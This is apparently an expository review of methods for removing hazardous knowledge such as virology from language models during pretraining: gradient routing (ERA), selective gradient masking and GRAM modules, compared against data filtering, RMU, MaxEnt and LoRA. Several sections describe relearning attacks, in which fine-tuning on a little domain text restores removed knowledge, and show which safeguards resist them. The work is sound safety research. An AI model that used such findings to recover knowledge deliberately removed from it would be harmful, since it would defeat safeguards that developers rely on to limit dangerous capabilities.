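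RMU was the only post-hoc method in the comparison. Cloud and colleagues mention another, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which makes models harder to retrain but damages their general performance. They left TAR out because it modifies a finished model while ERA works during training, so they don't consider the two directly comparable. The experiment therefore shows that ERA resists retraining better than RMU, a shallow method, but not whether it beats the most robust post-hoc methods.

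ERA made the model worse on the stories it was supposed to keep. Its retain loss was 1.67, against 1.59 for the ordinary model, so the typical probability of the correct token fell from about 20% to 19%. Filtering and RMU both did less damage. Cloud and colleagues attribute part of ERA's damage to the large share of forget stories in the training set. When forget data made up 5% of the training set or less, the gap in retain loss was negligible. This matters in practice because biology as a whole makes up less than 5% of English Wikipedia, and text on a narrower hazard would be rarer still.

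### The control run

Forget loss could rise after ablation even without routing, because deleting 320 neurons might damage any model and the repair on retain stories might make it forget the other stories. Cloud and colleagues therefore trained a control model with the same extra neurons, L1 penalty, ablation and repair, but with no masks on the gradients.

Ablation had almost no effect on this model. Its forget loss was 1.47, the same as the ordinary model's. Without routing, the extra neurons evidently hold nothing that the rest of the network needs, and a step or two of training on retain stories does not erase what the model knows about forests. The large rise in the ERA model's forget loss must therefore come from the masks.

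The control run cannot show how the masks cause the rise. They might have moved knowledge about forests into the new neurons, as intended, or taught the original neurons to avoid certain words.

### Virology in a larger model

Cloud and colleagues next tried to remove knowledge about viruses from a 20-layer model with 0.7 billion parameters. They trained it on about 13 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. To make sure the training data included virology, they added about half of the WMDP-bio forget set, a collection of biology papers that accompanies the WMDP benchmark.

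They routed the 20 virology tokens mentioned earlier to 80 reserved MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers. On these tokens, the multiplier for the original neurons in those layers was −0.00000005, so those neurons got practically no signal. In the story model, the original neurons got a strong reversed signal.

After training, the team deleted the 640 reserved neurons and repaired the model with 32 training steps on about 4 million tokens of FineWeb-Edu, keeping the deleted neurons out. To test relearning, they then trained the model for 20 steps on two samples from the biology papers and recorded the lowest loss on other papers from the same set. The table shows the losses at each stage, with the change from the first column in brackets.

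| Evaluation text | Before ablation | After ablation | After repair and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-bio forget set | 2.596 | 4.283 (+1.687) | 2.778 (+0.182) |
| The same, without the 20 routed tokens | 2.567 | 4.205 (+1.638) | 2.738 (+0.171) |
| FineWeb-Edu | 2.925 | 4.864 (+1.939) | 2.957 (+0.032) |

Ablation alone did not remove virology knowledge selectively. It increased the loss on general text even more than on the biology papers, and the typical probability of the correct token in general text fell to about a seventh of its earlier value. ERA lets retain data update the reserved neurons throughout training, so the model had come to rely on them for all kinds of text, and deleting them damaged its predictions generally.

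The difference appeared only after the repair. The loss on general text recovered almost completely, but the loss on biology papers stayed 0.182 higher, even though the model had just been trained on two of them. The correct token became about 17% less likely than before in the biology papers and about 3% less likely in general text. Cloud and colleagues call these results striking and conclude that they localized and robustly removed virology capabilities.

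That conclusion seems too strong. They report neither a filtered model nor a control run at this size, so we can't tell how high the loss would be for a model that had never read about viruses, or whether any ablation of this size would have left a gap. With a loss 0.18 higher, the model also keeps much of its ability to predict these papers.

A reader of the work pointed out a problem with the repair test. At each of the 32 repair steps, the model trained on new general text but on the same two biology samples. The biology loss might therefore have stayed higher only because the model had less varied biology text to relearn from. In response, the team retrained the ablated model on its original training mixture, which includes some of the biology papers, and did this 12 times with different data. The loss on general text again returned almost to its old level, while the loss on the biology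 papers remained about 0.1 above its old level. Some of the gap in the first test may have come from the uneven training, but the rest is evidence that the model recovers virology more slowly than other subjects.

### The tug of war

Cloud and colleagues suspected that their routing method sets up an "internal tug of war" between the new neurons and the original ones. The new neurons would learn to make the routed words more likely, while the original ones would learn to make them less likely. Deleting the new neurons would leave the effect of the original ones unopposed. The forget loss would then rise because the model gives the routed words low probability, even if the general parameters still held plenty of knowledge about forests.

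The derivative of the loss shows why this is plausible. A language model computes a score, called a logit, for each possible next token and turns these scores into probabilities. Let $p$ be the probability the model gives to "tree" at some point in a story, and $q$ the true probability that "tree" comes next. If "tree" comes next, the derivative of the loss with respect to the logit for "tree" is $p-1$, which is negative, so training raises the logit. If another word comes next, the derivative is $p$, which is positive, so training lowers it.

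Now suppose that the mask applies exactly where the next word is "tree", with multiplier $\alpha$, and that other words have no mask. The average signal about this logit that gets through the mask to the original neurons is

$$(1-q)\,p + \alpha\,q\,(p-1)$$

In ordinary training, $\alpha$ is 1 and the expression simplifies to $p-q$. It is zero when the model's probability is correct, so learning settles there. With $\alpha = 0$, only $(1-q)\,p$ remains, which is positive whenever the model's probability is above zero, so the original neurons always receive a signal to lower the logit. If $p$ and $q$ are both 0.2, for example, the signal is 0 in ordinary training, 0.16 with $\alpha = 0$, and 0.28 with $\alpha = -0.75$. The new neurons receive the full signal and have to raise the logit to compensate.

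This calculation covers only the parameters behind the mask. The attention heads, the last three layers and the output weights of the original neurons receive ordinary gradients, so the conflict may be weaker in practice.

Preliminary measurements by Cloud and colleagues suggest that the ERA model did more than suppress words. If it had only suppressed words, it should have done worse mainly on the routed ones. But compared with the filtered model, it had a lower average loss on the routed tokens in forget stories and a higher average loss on the other tokens.

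This only partly answers the doubt. Every story that contains the word "tree" is a forget story, so the filtered model never saw the word and presumably gives it almost no probability. A model that suppresses "tree" moderately could still do better than the filtered model. The higher loss on the other tokens might reflect the general damage from ERA, which also appears in its retain loss. Cloud and colleagues leave the learning dynamics of gradient routing as an open question.

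The virology experiment provides better evidence. Leaving out the 20 routed tokens reduced the rise in loss only from 0.182 to 0.171, so suppressing those tokens can't explain most of it. Related words might also have become less likely, since the model represents words with similar meanings in similar ways. The relearning test on the story model is also hard to reconcile with simple suppression. If the original neurons had merely been trained to suppress "tree", a few stories full of trees should have reversed that quickly, as they did for RMU. But ERA resisted relearning almost as well as filtering did.

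Some sample stories nevertheless look like the result of suppression. Cloud and colleagues generated them with models trained on 1.6 million stories instead of 400,000, and published the first two continuations of each opening. Given an opening about a big oak tree, the filtered model wrote fairly fluent stories with the oak tree as a character, but it seems not to have learned what an oak tree is. In one story the tree is called Bob and buys thread at a store. The ERA model wrote about squirrels, a branch and shade, but in broken sentences with words missing.

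The ERA model also left words out when the opening had nothing to do with trees. In a story about a girl named Lily, a toy turns up "under a big, and the boy was very happy". The missing noun is very likely "tree", and the words before it are what a model that knew about trees would write. Two samples per opening are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that the ERA model keeps some associations with forests that the filtered model never learned. Suppression and real removal may both contribute to the higher forget loss.

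### Tuning, damage and fine-tuning

ERA's results depend heavily on its many settings: the words to route, the layers to mask, the number of reserved neurons, the multipliers and the strength of the L1 penalty. Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that this sensitivity makes it hard to balance forgetting against general performance. They had to tune the story model carefully to limit the rise in retain loss, which was still noticeable. For a large model, where each attempt is a full training run, such tuning might take too much compute. The settings that work for a small model may also not carry over to a large one, since the two experiments used different settings, with a multiplier of −0.75 in one and practically zero in the other.

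General performance drops for at least two reasons. During training, the masks keep part of the forget stories' gradient from the original neurons, so those neurons learn less from a fifth of the text. After training, ablation removes neurons that the model also uses for general text. The repair mainly addresses the second problem. It works quickly, which suggests that the rest of the network needs only a small adjustment to work without the deleted neurons, but it can't make up for what the original neurons never learned.

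The team tried several ways of applying ERA to a finished model by fine-tuning, which would avoid the expense of pretraining, but none worked. One member suspected that once a network has settled on a way of representing a concept, it is too late to move that concept elsewhere. This fits the difficulty of removing knowledge after training, though a few failed attempts can't show that no version would succeed. Because of these failures, the team had to study ERA through pretraining, which makes experiments on large models expensive.

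The team took the damage to general performance as a sign that something was wrong with their setup. One member put the chance at about 40% that a modest change would make the separation more stable and less damaging, while others were less optimistic. One candidate was to mask the gradients of parameters instead of the signals at neuron outputs. They considered masking those signals far more aggressive. Shilov and colleagues later built their scheme on this idea. When some of the labels were wrong, it lost less general performance than the earlier form of gradient routing for the same amount of forgetting.

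## Selective gradient masking: stricter control of what is updated

Selective gradient masking (SGTM), Shilov and colleagues' method, masks parameter gradients in every block. It also trains the general parameters from the start to work without the reserved ones, so it needs no repair step after ablation.

The paper's two main tests remove Spanish from a model trained on children's stories and biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. The biology test is closer to practice because its labels came from a real classifier, which made the kinds of mistakes a developer would face.

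### The reserved part of each block

The reserved part of a block consists of whole neurons and whole attention heads. Each reserved neuron includes its input weights from the residual stream, its bias, and its output weights back to the stream. Each reserved head includes its query, key and value matrices, which determine which positions the head attends to and what it copies from them, and its slice of the matrix that writes the heads' results back to the stream.

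The Wikipedia model has 16 blocks, and each reserves one of its 32 heads and 64 of its 4,096 neurons. Based on the model's dimensions, this comes to about 4.2 million reserved parameters, or 1.7% of the total.

Some parameters don't belong to any single neuron or head. The biases added to the output of a whole MLP or attention layer count as general parameters, and so do the embeddings unless the developer decides otherwise. The normalization layers, which rescale the values inside each block, can learn from all the data.

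### Three treatments of the data

SGTM sorts the training data into labeled forget data, labeled retain data and unlabeled data, and treats each differently:

| Data | Forward pass | Reserved parameters | General parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled forget data | Normal | Learn | Do not learn |
| Unlabeled data | Normal | Learn | Learn |
| Labeled retain data | Reserved parameters set to zero | Do not learn | Learn |

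On forget data, SGTM masks the gradients of all the general parameters, which keeps the labeled biology out of the parameters that remain after ablation. The general parameters still contribute to the prediction, so the reserved ones can build on the grammar and general knowledge stored in the rest of the network.

Unlike ERA, SGTM also changes the forward pass on labeled retain data, by setting the reserved parameters to zero. If $L(\theta_R, \theta_G)$ is the loss with reserved parameters $\theta_R$ and general parameters $\theta_G$, the model trains on $L(0, \theta_G)$ for this data. This is the loss of the model that will remain after ablation, so the general parameters can't come to depend on the reserved ones as they did in ERA's virology experiment.

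Suppose the two-neuron network from the earlier example again receives the input 1 with the target 2, but the example is now labeled retain data. With the reserved weights $v_1$ and $w_1$ set to zero, the output is 0.5 instead of 1, so the error is larger, and the gradients of $v_2$ and $w_2$ are −1.5 and −0.75. One step with a learning rate of 0.1 brings the general part's output to about 0.70. An ordinary step would bring it only to 0.63, because the reserved neuron's contribution to the output would make the error smaller. The gradients of $v_1$ and $w_1$ are zero because each contains the other weight as a factor.

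Unlabeled documents, whose content is uncertain, train the whole network in the ordinary way. If the developer treated every document without a forget label as retain data, any biology in those documents would train only the general parameters, and ablation would not remove it. With ordinary training, the reserved parameters also learn much of it in practice.

In the Wikipedia experiment, the team labeled a random 10% of the articles not classified as biology as retain data and left the other 90% unlabeled. The retain data therefore probably included some medical articles that contain biology. A developer with a graded classifier could label only the most clearly harmless documents as retain data, as Shilov and colleagues intend.

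### Why masking parameters is less disruptive

In the two-neuron example, an activation mask halved the signal to an earlier layer. With SGTM's proportions the change would be much larger, because only 64 of a block's 4,096 neurons would pass a backward signal on forget data. Activation masks would therefore train the reserved neurons in earlier blocks as if later blocks hardly responded to what those neurons write into the residual stream, a problem that parameter masks avoid.

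Activation masks also let forget data update the output weights of the general neurons and heads. These weights make up about a third of all parameters in a model of this shape. ERA also let forget data update some whole layers.

SGTM protects all these parameters, at the price of computing many gradients only to throw them away.

### Removing biology from Wikipedia

Shilov and colleagues trained the model on English Wikipedia, which came to about 3.7 billion tokens. Wikipedia's content classifier scores every article on 64 topics, and they labeled each article with its highest-scoring topic. They trained for about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to make good use of compute. That came to about 5.1 billion tokens, so training made more than one pass through the articles.

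The baselines were an ordinary model and the two filtered models from the earlier comparison. The weak filter removed biology articles, and the strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. Both filtered models trained for as many steps as the ordinary model, so text on other subjects replaced the removed articles.

The team tested all the models on held-out articles from three areas: biology (the forget set), adjacent fields (medicine, chemistry and environment) and general knowledge (culture, geography, history and society). There were 5,000 articles for each topic. General knowledge didn't include physics, mathematics or computing, so the results don't show how SGTM affected those subjects. Reported losses are averages of three runs.

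They compared the methods by plotting biology loss against retain loss at regular intervals throughout training. This is useful because an undertrained model is bad at everything, so it has a high biology loss too. At any given loss on general knowledge or on the adjacent fields, the SGTM model had a higher biology loss than either filtered model. On the adjacent fields, the weak filter had a better trade-off than the strict one.

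To test whether the result depended on biology, the team repeated the experiment with "Military and Warfare" as the forget data and history, biography and transportation as the related fields. The pattern was the same, and SGTM again had a somewhat higher final loss on the retain data.

### From loss to training compute

A difference in loss is hard to interpret by itself, because going from a loss of 3 to 2 takes far more training than going from 10 to 9. Shilov and colleagues therefore convert each loss into the amount of compute an ordinary model would need to reach it.

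They trained ordinary models of 34, 64, 125 and 254 million parameters on the unfiltered data, each with about 20 tokens per parameter. They estimated compute as six operations per parameter per token. For each of the three test areas, they then fitted a curve relating the loss $\ell$ to the compute $C$:

$$\ell = \alpha\, C^{-\beta}$$

Let $\ell_0$ be the loss of the full-size ordinary model, which used compute $C_0$, and let $\ell_1$ be the loss of a model after removal. Solving the equation for $C$ and dividing gives

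$$\frac{C_1}{C_0} = \left(\frac{\ell_0}{\ell_1}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The compute penalty is 1 minus this ratio. The constant $\alpha$ cancels, so only the exponent matters.

This example uses $\beta = 0.1$ for illustration, not one of the fitted values. If the ordinary model has a loss of 2.50 and the other model has 2.75, an ordinary model could reach 2.75 with $(2.50/2.75)^{10}$, or about 39%, of the compute. The penalty is therefore about 61%, although the loss is only 10% higher. With the same exponent, a 5% penalty corresponds to a loss about 0.5% higher, and a 99% penalty to a loss about 58% higher.

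These are the penalties for the final models:

| Test area | SGTM | Weak filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 38% | 7% | 67% |
| General knowledge | 5% | −10% | −15% |

The aim is a high penalty for biology and a low one for the other areas. All three methods removed most of the model's ability to predict biology text. SGTM's advantage is larger than it looks in the table, because its 99% penalty leaves the equivalent of 1% of the ordinary model's compute, compared with 5% for the weak filter. The 1% figure is less certain because it relies on extending the fitted curve beyond the measured range. The smallest model used to fit the curve had about 1.8% of the compute of the largest one.

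The SGTM model kept less biology than either filtered model. In the adjacent fields of medicine and chemistry, it kept more than the strictly filtered model but lost much more than the weakly filtered one. The lack of biology articles can't explain all of this drop, because the weak filter removed the same articles with a penalty of only 7%. Some of the rest may come from SGTM removing the biology in medical articles, as intended, and some from medicine ending up in the reserved parameters. The loss on whole articles can't separate these two causes.

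Shilov and colleagues give SGTM's compute penalty on general knowledge as 5% in their analysis of compute and 6% in their introduction. The filtered models have negative penalties, meaning that an ordinary model would need more compute to match them. SGTM's penalty is therefore larger when measured against filtering. Its model matches an ordinary model trained with 0.95 times the compute, while the weakly filtered model matches one trained with 1.10 times, a difference of about 14%.

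The team attributes the filtered models' gains to the extra general text that replaced the removed articles. This probably explains only part of the weak filter's gain. Biology was 3.7% of the tokens, so removing it makes room for about 4% more of everything else, not 10%. Small errors in the measured loss or the fitted curve could account for the difference, since a tiny change in loss corresponds to several percent of compute.

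Roland and colleagues later used a related measure, the compute ratio. They fit a curve to the validation loss of a single ordinary model during its training and find the step at which it reached the same loss as the model being tested. A compute ratio of 0.65 means that the tested model predicts a subject as well as the ordinary model did after 65% of its training. The ordinary model has a ratio of 1, and perfect removal would give a ratio of 0 on the forget data. The two measures may differ slightly, because the earlier one compares a model with smaller models that finished their training, while the compute ratio compares it with a full-size model partway through training.

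### Calibration and the loss on single tokens

An ablated model might have a high forget loss merely because it gives certain words extremely low probabilities, as the suspected tug of war in ERA could cause. Shilov and colleagues reduce the problem by calibrating every model before measuring its loss. After training, they add one adjustable number to the score of each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. They train only these numbers, on both forget and retain data, to minimize

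$$\ell_{\text{forget}} + 100\,\ell_{\text{retain}}$$

The number added for each token is the same in every context, so it can make a token more likely overall but can't teach the model where the token belongs. The factor of 100 prevents the calibration from improving the forget loss at the expense of the retain loss. The filtered models get the same calibration, which uses forget data they never trained on.

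Suppose an ablated model gives the word "enzyme" a probability of one in a million in every context, and the word makes up one in 1,000 tokens of biology text and one in 100,000 tokens of other text. Minimizing the weighted loss then raises its probability to roughly 20 in a million. The loss on each occurrence falls from 13.8 to about 10.8, which is still very high. Calibration removes the most extreme suppression, but a model that had only learned to avoid biology words could still have a high forget loss afterward.

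A high average loss can also come from a small share of the tokens. If 95% of the tokens had a loss of 2 and the other 5% a loss of 20, the average would be 2.9, although the model predicted nearly all the text as well as before. To check for this, the team plotted the losses on individual tokens in the biology test set. Compared with the filtered models, the SGTM model had more tokens with moderately high losses but no long tail of extreme ones, so its higher forget loss comes from many biology tokens rather than a few. The team made the plot after calibration, which is meant to remove extreme losses, so the plot can't show how many there were before.

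### Relearning biology

The relearning test is a better check for suppression. Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned all the parameters of each model on an equal mixture of biology and other text. The SGTM model and the strictly filtered model from the earlier comparison both needed 350 steps to reach the ordinary model's biology loss, but the SGTM model's loss stayed higher for about the first 150 steps.

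All the counts are multiples of 25, so the SGTM model's small lead over the weakly filtered model, which needed 325, may only reflect how often the team measured the loss. The SGTM model clearly resisted about as well as the filtered models, and seven times as long as the model treated with RMU, which needed 50.

The SGTM model was also slightly worse at general knowledge, and a weaker model might relearn anything more slowly. To test this explanation, the team ran the same fine-tuning on earlier checkpoints of the filtered models that were about as weak on general knowledge as the finished SGTM model. Out of 9,689 training steps, they used the checkpoint at step 8,500 for the weak filter and step 8,000 for the strict filter.

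The SGTM model now took about as many steps as the weakly filtered one, and its biology loss was higher than the strictly filtered model's only for about the first 100 steps. The model's general weakness therefore explains little of its resistance. But early in the fine-tuning, its biology loss fell faster than the weakly filtered model's, before the two curves met. The team concludes that SGTM may have removed some of the biology only superficially. Some knowledge may have remained in the general parameters and become useful again after a small adjustment.

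### Other ways of masking

To find out which features of SGTM matter, Shilov and colleagues trained four other versions on Wikipedia. The versions that reserve heads or neurons used the same numbers as SGTM. They differ in what forget data can change:

| Version | Effect on forget data |
|---|---|
| SGTM | Trains only the reserved parameters |
| Joint projection | Also trains the output weights of all neurons and heads |
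| Joint attention | Also trains those output weights and everything else in the attention layers |
| Activation-gradient masking | Stops the backward signal at general neurons, in only some layers |
| Activation masking | Switches off the general parts in the forward pass |

The joint versions ended with a lower retain loss than SGTM on both general knowledge and the adjacent fields. But at equal retain loss, they forgot less biology than SGTM or either filter. The joint projection version differs from SGTM only in the output weights, so the result confirms that these weights are an important route for forget knowledge. Protecting them is worth the extra retain loss if the developer cares most about removing the knowledge.

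Activation-gradient masking, the earlier form of gradient routing, gave about the same trade-off between biology loss and retain loss as the weak filter, but the model learned far more slowly. At the end of training, its losses on both kinds of text were about the same as those of the weakly filtered model 20% of the way through training. This fits the argument that blocking backward signals disturbs the rest of the network.

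The comparison isn't a verdict on ERA as a whole. This version used simple zero masks, without ERA's weights for individual tokens.

Activation masking goes further and switches off the general parts while the model predicts forget data, so the reserved parameters have to predict biology text with little help. Its trade-off was also close to that of the weak filter. It learned less efficiently than the filtered model but more efficiently than activation-gradient masking.

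### The model before ablation

With its standard settings, SGTM produced a model that was weak at biology even before ablation. The model had an 85% compute penalty on biology, meaning that it predicted biology text about as well as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the compute. A single SGTM run with these settings therefore does not provide both a model with biology knowledge and one without it, which gradient routing could in principle do.

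The strict masks are probably why the model never becomes good at biology. Labeled biology articles update only 1.7% of the parameters, while in ordinary training they would update the whole network. The general parameters learn biology only from other articles that happen to contain some.

Shilov and colleagues therefore tried looser settings. In one configuration, they reserved 256 neurons per block instead of 64 and let biology data update the embeddings and the MLP output weights. They also labeled 25% of the general articles as retain data instead of 10%. Before ablation, the penalty on biology fell to 30%. The penalty on the adjacent fields was 3%, and the model was 1% better than the ordinary one on general knowledge.

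After ablation, this model had an 88% compute penalty on biology, compared with 95% for filtering. It therefore performed on biology like an ordinary model trained with 12% of the compute, more than twice the equivalent for the filtered model. With the configurations tested so far, a developer who wants a model that is both safe and good at biology must accept less complete removal. The team describes these results as early findings and leaves the search for the best settings to future work.

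### Separation in the rest of the network

Later research suggests that SGTM also changes how the whole network represents biology. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) used SGTM to test an old intuition that if a model represents two subjects in similar ways, removing one after training should damage its knowledge of the other.

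The researchers trained six models with the Wikipedia setup, using SGTM for the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of the steps and ordinary training before that. They didn't ablate the reserved parameters. For 1,024 samples at a time, they averaged the final layer's activations over each stretch of text and measured how clearly biology formed a separate group.

As the share of SGTM steps increased, biology moved further from the general retain articles on all three statistical measures, with the biggest change between 40% and 60%. Biology also moved away from the adjacent fields, by about two thirds as much. The adjacent fields and the general retain articles moved apart as well, although SGTM treats them identically. Wybitul and colleagues suspect that unlabeled biology in the adjacent articles caused this separation, which was only a quarter to a third as large as the one between biology and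 the general retain articles.

They then applied RMU and two other unlearning methods to all six models and compared how much the retain loss rose when the forget loss had risen by 0.4. With RMU and a form of gradient ascent that directly raises the loss on forget data, this rise was about four times smaller in the most separated models than in the ordinary one. With the third method, which pushes the weights away from their original values, it was only 1.3 times smaller, and the measurement errors overlapped.

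The result suggests that training with SGTM could make later unlearning less harmful, even if the developer never deletes the reserved part. The evidence about the cause is weaker because, as the team acknowledges, SGTM may have changed other properties of the models besides the separation between subjects. The team also did not test whether the unlearned models resist relearning.

Some dual-use abilities might also be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly. Anthropic lists this as an open problem, and it would limit data filtering as well as gradient routing.

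### Loss as a proxy, and knowledge in the prompt

The SGTM results measure only how well models predict text. A model that predicts biology articles poorly can still answer some practical biology questions correctly. Shilov and colleagues could not check for this because their models were too small to give meaningful results on tests of dangerous capabilities such as WMDP. They also note that they used Wikipedia's biology articles as a proxy for truly hazardous knowledge, and that these articles probably make up a larger share of the training text than hazardous material does in real training data.

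The evidence for data filtering is more direct. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data and trained models from scratch. Accuracy on an evaluation of harmful capabilities fell by 33% relative to random guessing, while useful abilities remained. Neither SGTM nor its successor by Roland and colleagues has a comparable test on a downstream task.

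The comparison with filtering could also change in a larger model. Such a model may learn a subject from very few examples, so the harmful documents that a filter misses could matter more than they do in a model of 254 million parameters. Shilov and colleagues therefore caution against concluding from the 95% penalty that filtering is good enough. The same concern applies to SGTM's 99% penalty, since a stronger model might also make better use of the little knowledge left in the general parameters.

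Even if the target knowledge were completely removed, a model could still read, summarize and reason about information in the prompt. A user could paste in a scientific paper and ask the model to explain its methods. Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to have this weakness, as the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues do, but they did not test it.

How much this matters depends on what the attacker already has. An attacker without the hazardous text gets little from a model that doesn't know it either, but one who has the text and can't understand it may get help, especially if the model can search for documents itself. Shilov and colleagues therefore see removal as one layer of defence among several. Checks on prompts, documents and answers would still have to deal with hazardous information that enters the model during use.

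## Many removable parts in one model: modules for domains and neurons for documents

Selective gradient masking gives a model one removable part, and with the standard settings the model was weak at biology even before ablation. A company that wants to offer knowledge of different subjects to different customers needs a model with several removable parts, and the model has to be good at each subject while the part for that subject is switched on.

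Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, had already proposed building small expert modules into a model and training them with gradient routing. The proposal was theoretical, and its modules would detect the risk category of an answer so that the system could compare it with the user's verified credentials. Roland and colleagues' method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), instead uses modules to hold the knowledge itself.

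### Extra neurons for each domain

GRAM adds extra neurons to the MLP in every block and divides them into modules, one for each hazardous domain. The modules are the reserved parameters. The original MLPs, the attention heads and the embeddings are the general parameters. The main experiment uses a model with 800 million parameters. Each of its 24 blocks has 6,400 general MLP neurons and 640 neurons for each of the four modules. Across all blocks, each module has 49.2 million parameters.

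The output of an MLP layer is the output of the general MLP plus that of every module that is switched on:

$$h_{\text{out}} = E_0(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_{i=1}^{4} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

Here $E_0$ is the general MLP, $E_i$ is module $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. Mixture-of-experts models also split their MLPs into parts, but they learn a router that picks the parts for each token. GRAM has no router; the batch's label determines which modules run during training, and the developer chooses which ones run afterward.

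Two probabilities control the training. The first, $p_{as}$, is the chance that the general parameters learn from a batch of domain text. The second, $p_{cr}$, is the chance that a randomly chosen module runs on a batch of general text. With virology as the example domain, there are four cases:

| Batch | Probability | Parts that run | Parts that learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | $p_{as}$ | General parameters, virology module | Both |
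| Virology | $1-p_{as}$ | General parameters, virology module | Virology module only |
| General text | $p_{cr}$ | General parameters, one random module | Both |
| General text | $1-p_{cr}$ | General parameters | General parameters |

A module that is off contributes nothing and is not updated, so virology text never changes the cybersecurity module. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a summary for general readers, describes the general weights as frozen on all virology text. That corresponds to $p_{as}=0$, but the main experiment used $p_{as}=0.5$.

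### What the two probabilities trade

Roland and colleagues report their results as compute ratios. A ratio of 0.5 means the model predicts the text as well as an ordinary model of the same size did halfway through its training on all the data. A ratio above 1 means it predicts the text better than the ordinary model did at the end of that training.

Tests on children's stories show what happens when $p_{as}$ goes from one extreme to the other:

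| General parameters learn from domain text | General text | Kept domain | Removed domains | Removed domains after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ($p_{as}=0$) | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Always ($p_{as}=1$) | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

When the general parameters learn from all the domain text, the model improves on every subject, including those that ablation should remove, and a little fine-tuning almost completely restores its ability on them. The developer therefore has to choose how much quality to give up for more thorough removal.

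Running a random module on some of the general text prevents a different problem. If modules never run on general text ($p_{cr}=0$), the general parameters alone reach a ratio of 0.98, but switching on a module lowers it to 0.87, because the module adds its output to ordinary sentences without having trained on them. When $p_{cr}$ is between 0.4 and 0.8, the ratio is about 0.93 with or without a module. If a module runs on every general batch ($p_{cr}=1$), the general parameters come to depend on having a module, and ablating all the modules lowers their ratio to 0.79. The same kind of dependence damaged ERA's virology model when Cloud and colleagues deleted its reserved neurons.

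Roland and colleagues recommend values of 0.3 to 0.5 for $p_{as}$ and 0.2 to 0.5 for $p_{cr}$. With four modules and $p_{cr}=0.2$, each module runs on about 5% of the general batches, while its own domain's text makes up about 1% of the training mixture or less. A virology module therefore also learns a lot of ordinary language. To keep the domain signal strong, the team sampled domain text at three or four times its share of the data and cut the general text to keep the total computation equal.

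### Stories with four removable topics

The first full test used SimpleStories, a collection of 2 million short children's stories written by a language model, each on one of 48 topics. The team used the first four topics in alphabetical order as its domains: deadlines, alien encounters, bygone eras and cultural traditions. They trained a 26-million-parameter model with one module for each domain and treated the other 44 topics as general text.

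They compared GRAM with data filtering, which required five separate models. One trained only on the 44 general topics, and each of the others added one of the four domains. These are the compute ratios for the four topics when the filtered model had never trained on them and the GRAM model had all its modules off:

| Topic | Filtering | GRAM, all modules off |
|---|---|---|
| Deadlines | 0.64 | 0.61 |
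| Alien encounters | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Cultural traditions | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Bygone eras | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The numbers agree closely, and the effect of removal depends heavily on the topic. A model that never read a story about bygone eras still predicts such stories almost as well as one that did, presumably because the other topics teach nearly everything needed to predict them. Neither method can remove what the model learns from those other topics. Switching on a topic's module raised that topic's ratio to between 0.93 and 0.99.

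Sample continuations are consistent with the measurements. One story opens with a boy called Samuel waking before dawn to a strange whirring outside his home. With the alien module on, the GRAM model continued with a small glowing alien in the yard. With the module off, it wrote about tiny robots working in the fields, and the filtered model also wrote about a robot. These are single samples, but the GRAM model with the module off wrote a coherent story without aliens, whereas the ERA model's text was missing nouns.

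After 75 steps of fine-tuning on 128 stories per topic, the average ratio on removed topics rose from 0.77 to 0.86 for GRAM and from 0.78 to 0.87 for filtering. For MaxEnt, an unlearning method that fine-tunes a finished model to spread its predictions on forget data as evenly as possible over all tokens, the ratio rose from 0.84 to 0.98, which is nearly full recovery.

DEMix, the older modular design, did very badly, with a ratio of 0.25 on general stories, probably because each of its separate MLPs must learn basic English from its own share of the stories.

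GRAM also worked with more topics. Roland and colleagues raised the number of modules from 4 to 20 while keeping the domains' total share of the text at 20%. The ratio on general stories stayed at about 0.88. On removed topics it stayed between 0.65 and 0.74, rising modestly as each module got less text of its own.

### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

The 800-million-parameter model trained on about 16 billion tokens of general text from educational web pages, program code and scientific papers. Four domains contributed about 40 million tokens each, or 0.25% of the total: virology papers, papers on computer security and networks, papers on nuclear physics, and code in Lisp. Lisp, a rare programming language, stood in for specialized or proprietary code. The scientific papers in the general text had the same format as the domain papers, so that a gap between them would reflect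 subject matter rather than format.

The comparison also included LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps a trained weight matrix fixed and learns a correction to it. The correction is the product of two much thinner matrices, so it has few parameters. The team trained a model on general text only, froze it, and then trained one set of corrections, called an adapter, for each domain. Each adapter had as many parameters as a GRAM module. If the labels are perfect, deleting an adapter leaves a model that never trained on that domain, so LoRA removes knowledge in the same way as filtering.

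Roland and colleagues give these averages over five versions of each model, one with no domain and four with a single domain:

| Method | Training runs | General text | Kept domain | Removed domains | Removed domains after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 5 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| GRAM | 1 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| LoRA on a filtered model | 1, in two phases | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
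| MaxEnt | 1, then unlearning for each version | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 0.91 |

In the relearning test, the team fine-tuned for up to 200 passes over the text and kept the best result. MaxEnt had the lowest ratio before this test and by far the highest after it, so it had mostly hidden the knowledge rather than removed it.

GRAM resisted relearning much better than MaxEnt, but not quite as well as filtering. Its ratio rose by 0.09, compared with 0.05 for filtering and LoRA, and the error ranges of the final values do not overlap. GRAM probably did worse than filtering because its general parameters learned from about half of the domain batches and so retained some knowledge that fine-tuning could recover. The attack used only half a million tokens, 1.3% of the model's training text on each subject. Roland and colleagues expect partial recovery with substantially more text, even from filtered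 models.

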